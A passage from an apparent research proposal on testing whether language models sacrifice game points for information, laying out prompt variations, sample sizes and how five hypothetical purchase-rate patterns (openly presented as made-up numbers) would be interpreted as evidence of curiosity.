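The researchers should repeat every experiment with different wording, because Loya and colleagues found that models' performance in the horizon task varied with the prompt. Five versions could use different words for the offer of information and the points the model must give up for it. One could tell the model to maximize points, and another could let it use its points as it likes. All should avoid words such as "expert", "need" and "check", which might encourage the model to choose the information. The researchers should also vary the order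 of the options.

Each model would play 200 short games for each combination of three kinds of information, four amounts of reward to give up and five prompts, or 12,000 games in total. That gives 1,000 games for each kind of information at each amount of reward. If a model gave up reward for the answer in 40% of games and for the letters in 10%, the margin of error on the 30-point difference would be about 3.6 percentage points, or somewhat more if the same questions are repeated. People could play the same games for money, which would provide the human comparison that the expert task lacks.

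### What the results would mean

The table shows five possible patterns, with made-up purchase rates at prices of 0, 1, 5 and 20 points.

| Pattern | Buys the answer | Buys the random letters |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for information | 90%, 60%, 30%, 5% | 50%, 5%, 2%, 1% |
| Takes information only when it is free | 90%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 50%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Accepts most offers | 80%, 75%, 75%, 70% | 80%, 75%, 75%, 70% |
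| Wants the answer at any price | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% |
| Buys more when there is a price | 40%, 55%, 60%, 60% | 10%, 25%, 30%, 30% |

The first pattern would be the best evidence that a model gives up reward for information. The model gives up an average of 0.78 points per game for answers and only 0.09 for random letters. It also chooses fewer answers when each one takes more points, so its choices indicate roughly how many points it will give up for an answer.

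To meet Wang and Hayden's third condition, the model would also have to give up more reward when there is more to learn. If it considers all four options equally likely, the answer provides 2 bits of information. If it is 97% sure of one option and divides the rest evenly among the others, the answer provides only 0.24 bits. A curious model should usually give up more reward in the first case.

The researchers could also tell the model whether its answer was right before making the offer, as in the word game. That would rule out a wish to check its work as the reason for its purchases. Even then, as with the pigeons, we couldn't tell from the purchases whether the cause was curiosity or a habit from training.

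The second pattern would show at most a weak preference for knowing the answer. If the model started giving up points for answers but not for letters when the prompt let it use its points freely, the instruction to maximize points would have been keeping it from acting on a stronger preference. If nothing changed, the simplest explanation would be that the answer is worth less than 1 point to the model.

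We can learn nothing about curiosity from a model that accepts most offers, even if it gives up reward for many answers. In an experiment without the random letters, researchers could easily mistake this third pattern for a strong desire to know.

The fourth pattern is harder to interpret, because the model clearly prefers the answer but its choice doesn't change with the price. Its choices about the two boxes would help explain why. If it also buys the 6-point signal for 20 points, the price probably has little effect on its choices in general. If it refuses the signal at 20 points but still buys the answer, it seems to value the answer at more than 20 points, and the researchers should try higher prices.

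The fifth pattern resembles the expert task, where many models were more likely to ask when asking had a price. The model buys the answer 30 percentage points more often than the letters at every price, so it seems to prefer information. But it buys both more often when they have a price than when they are free, so the price it accepts doesn't show how much the answer is worth to it.

These patterns would also have to hold across the five prompts. If a model gave up reward for answers with only one prompt, that would be stronger evidence of the wording's effect than of the model's curiosity.
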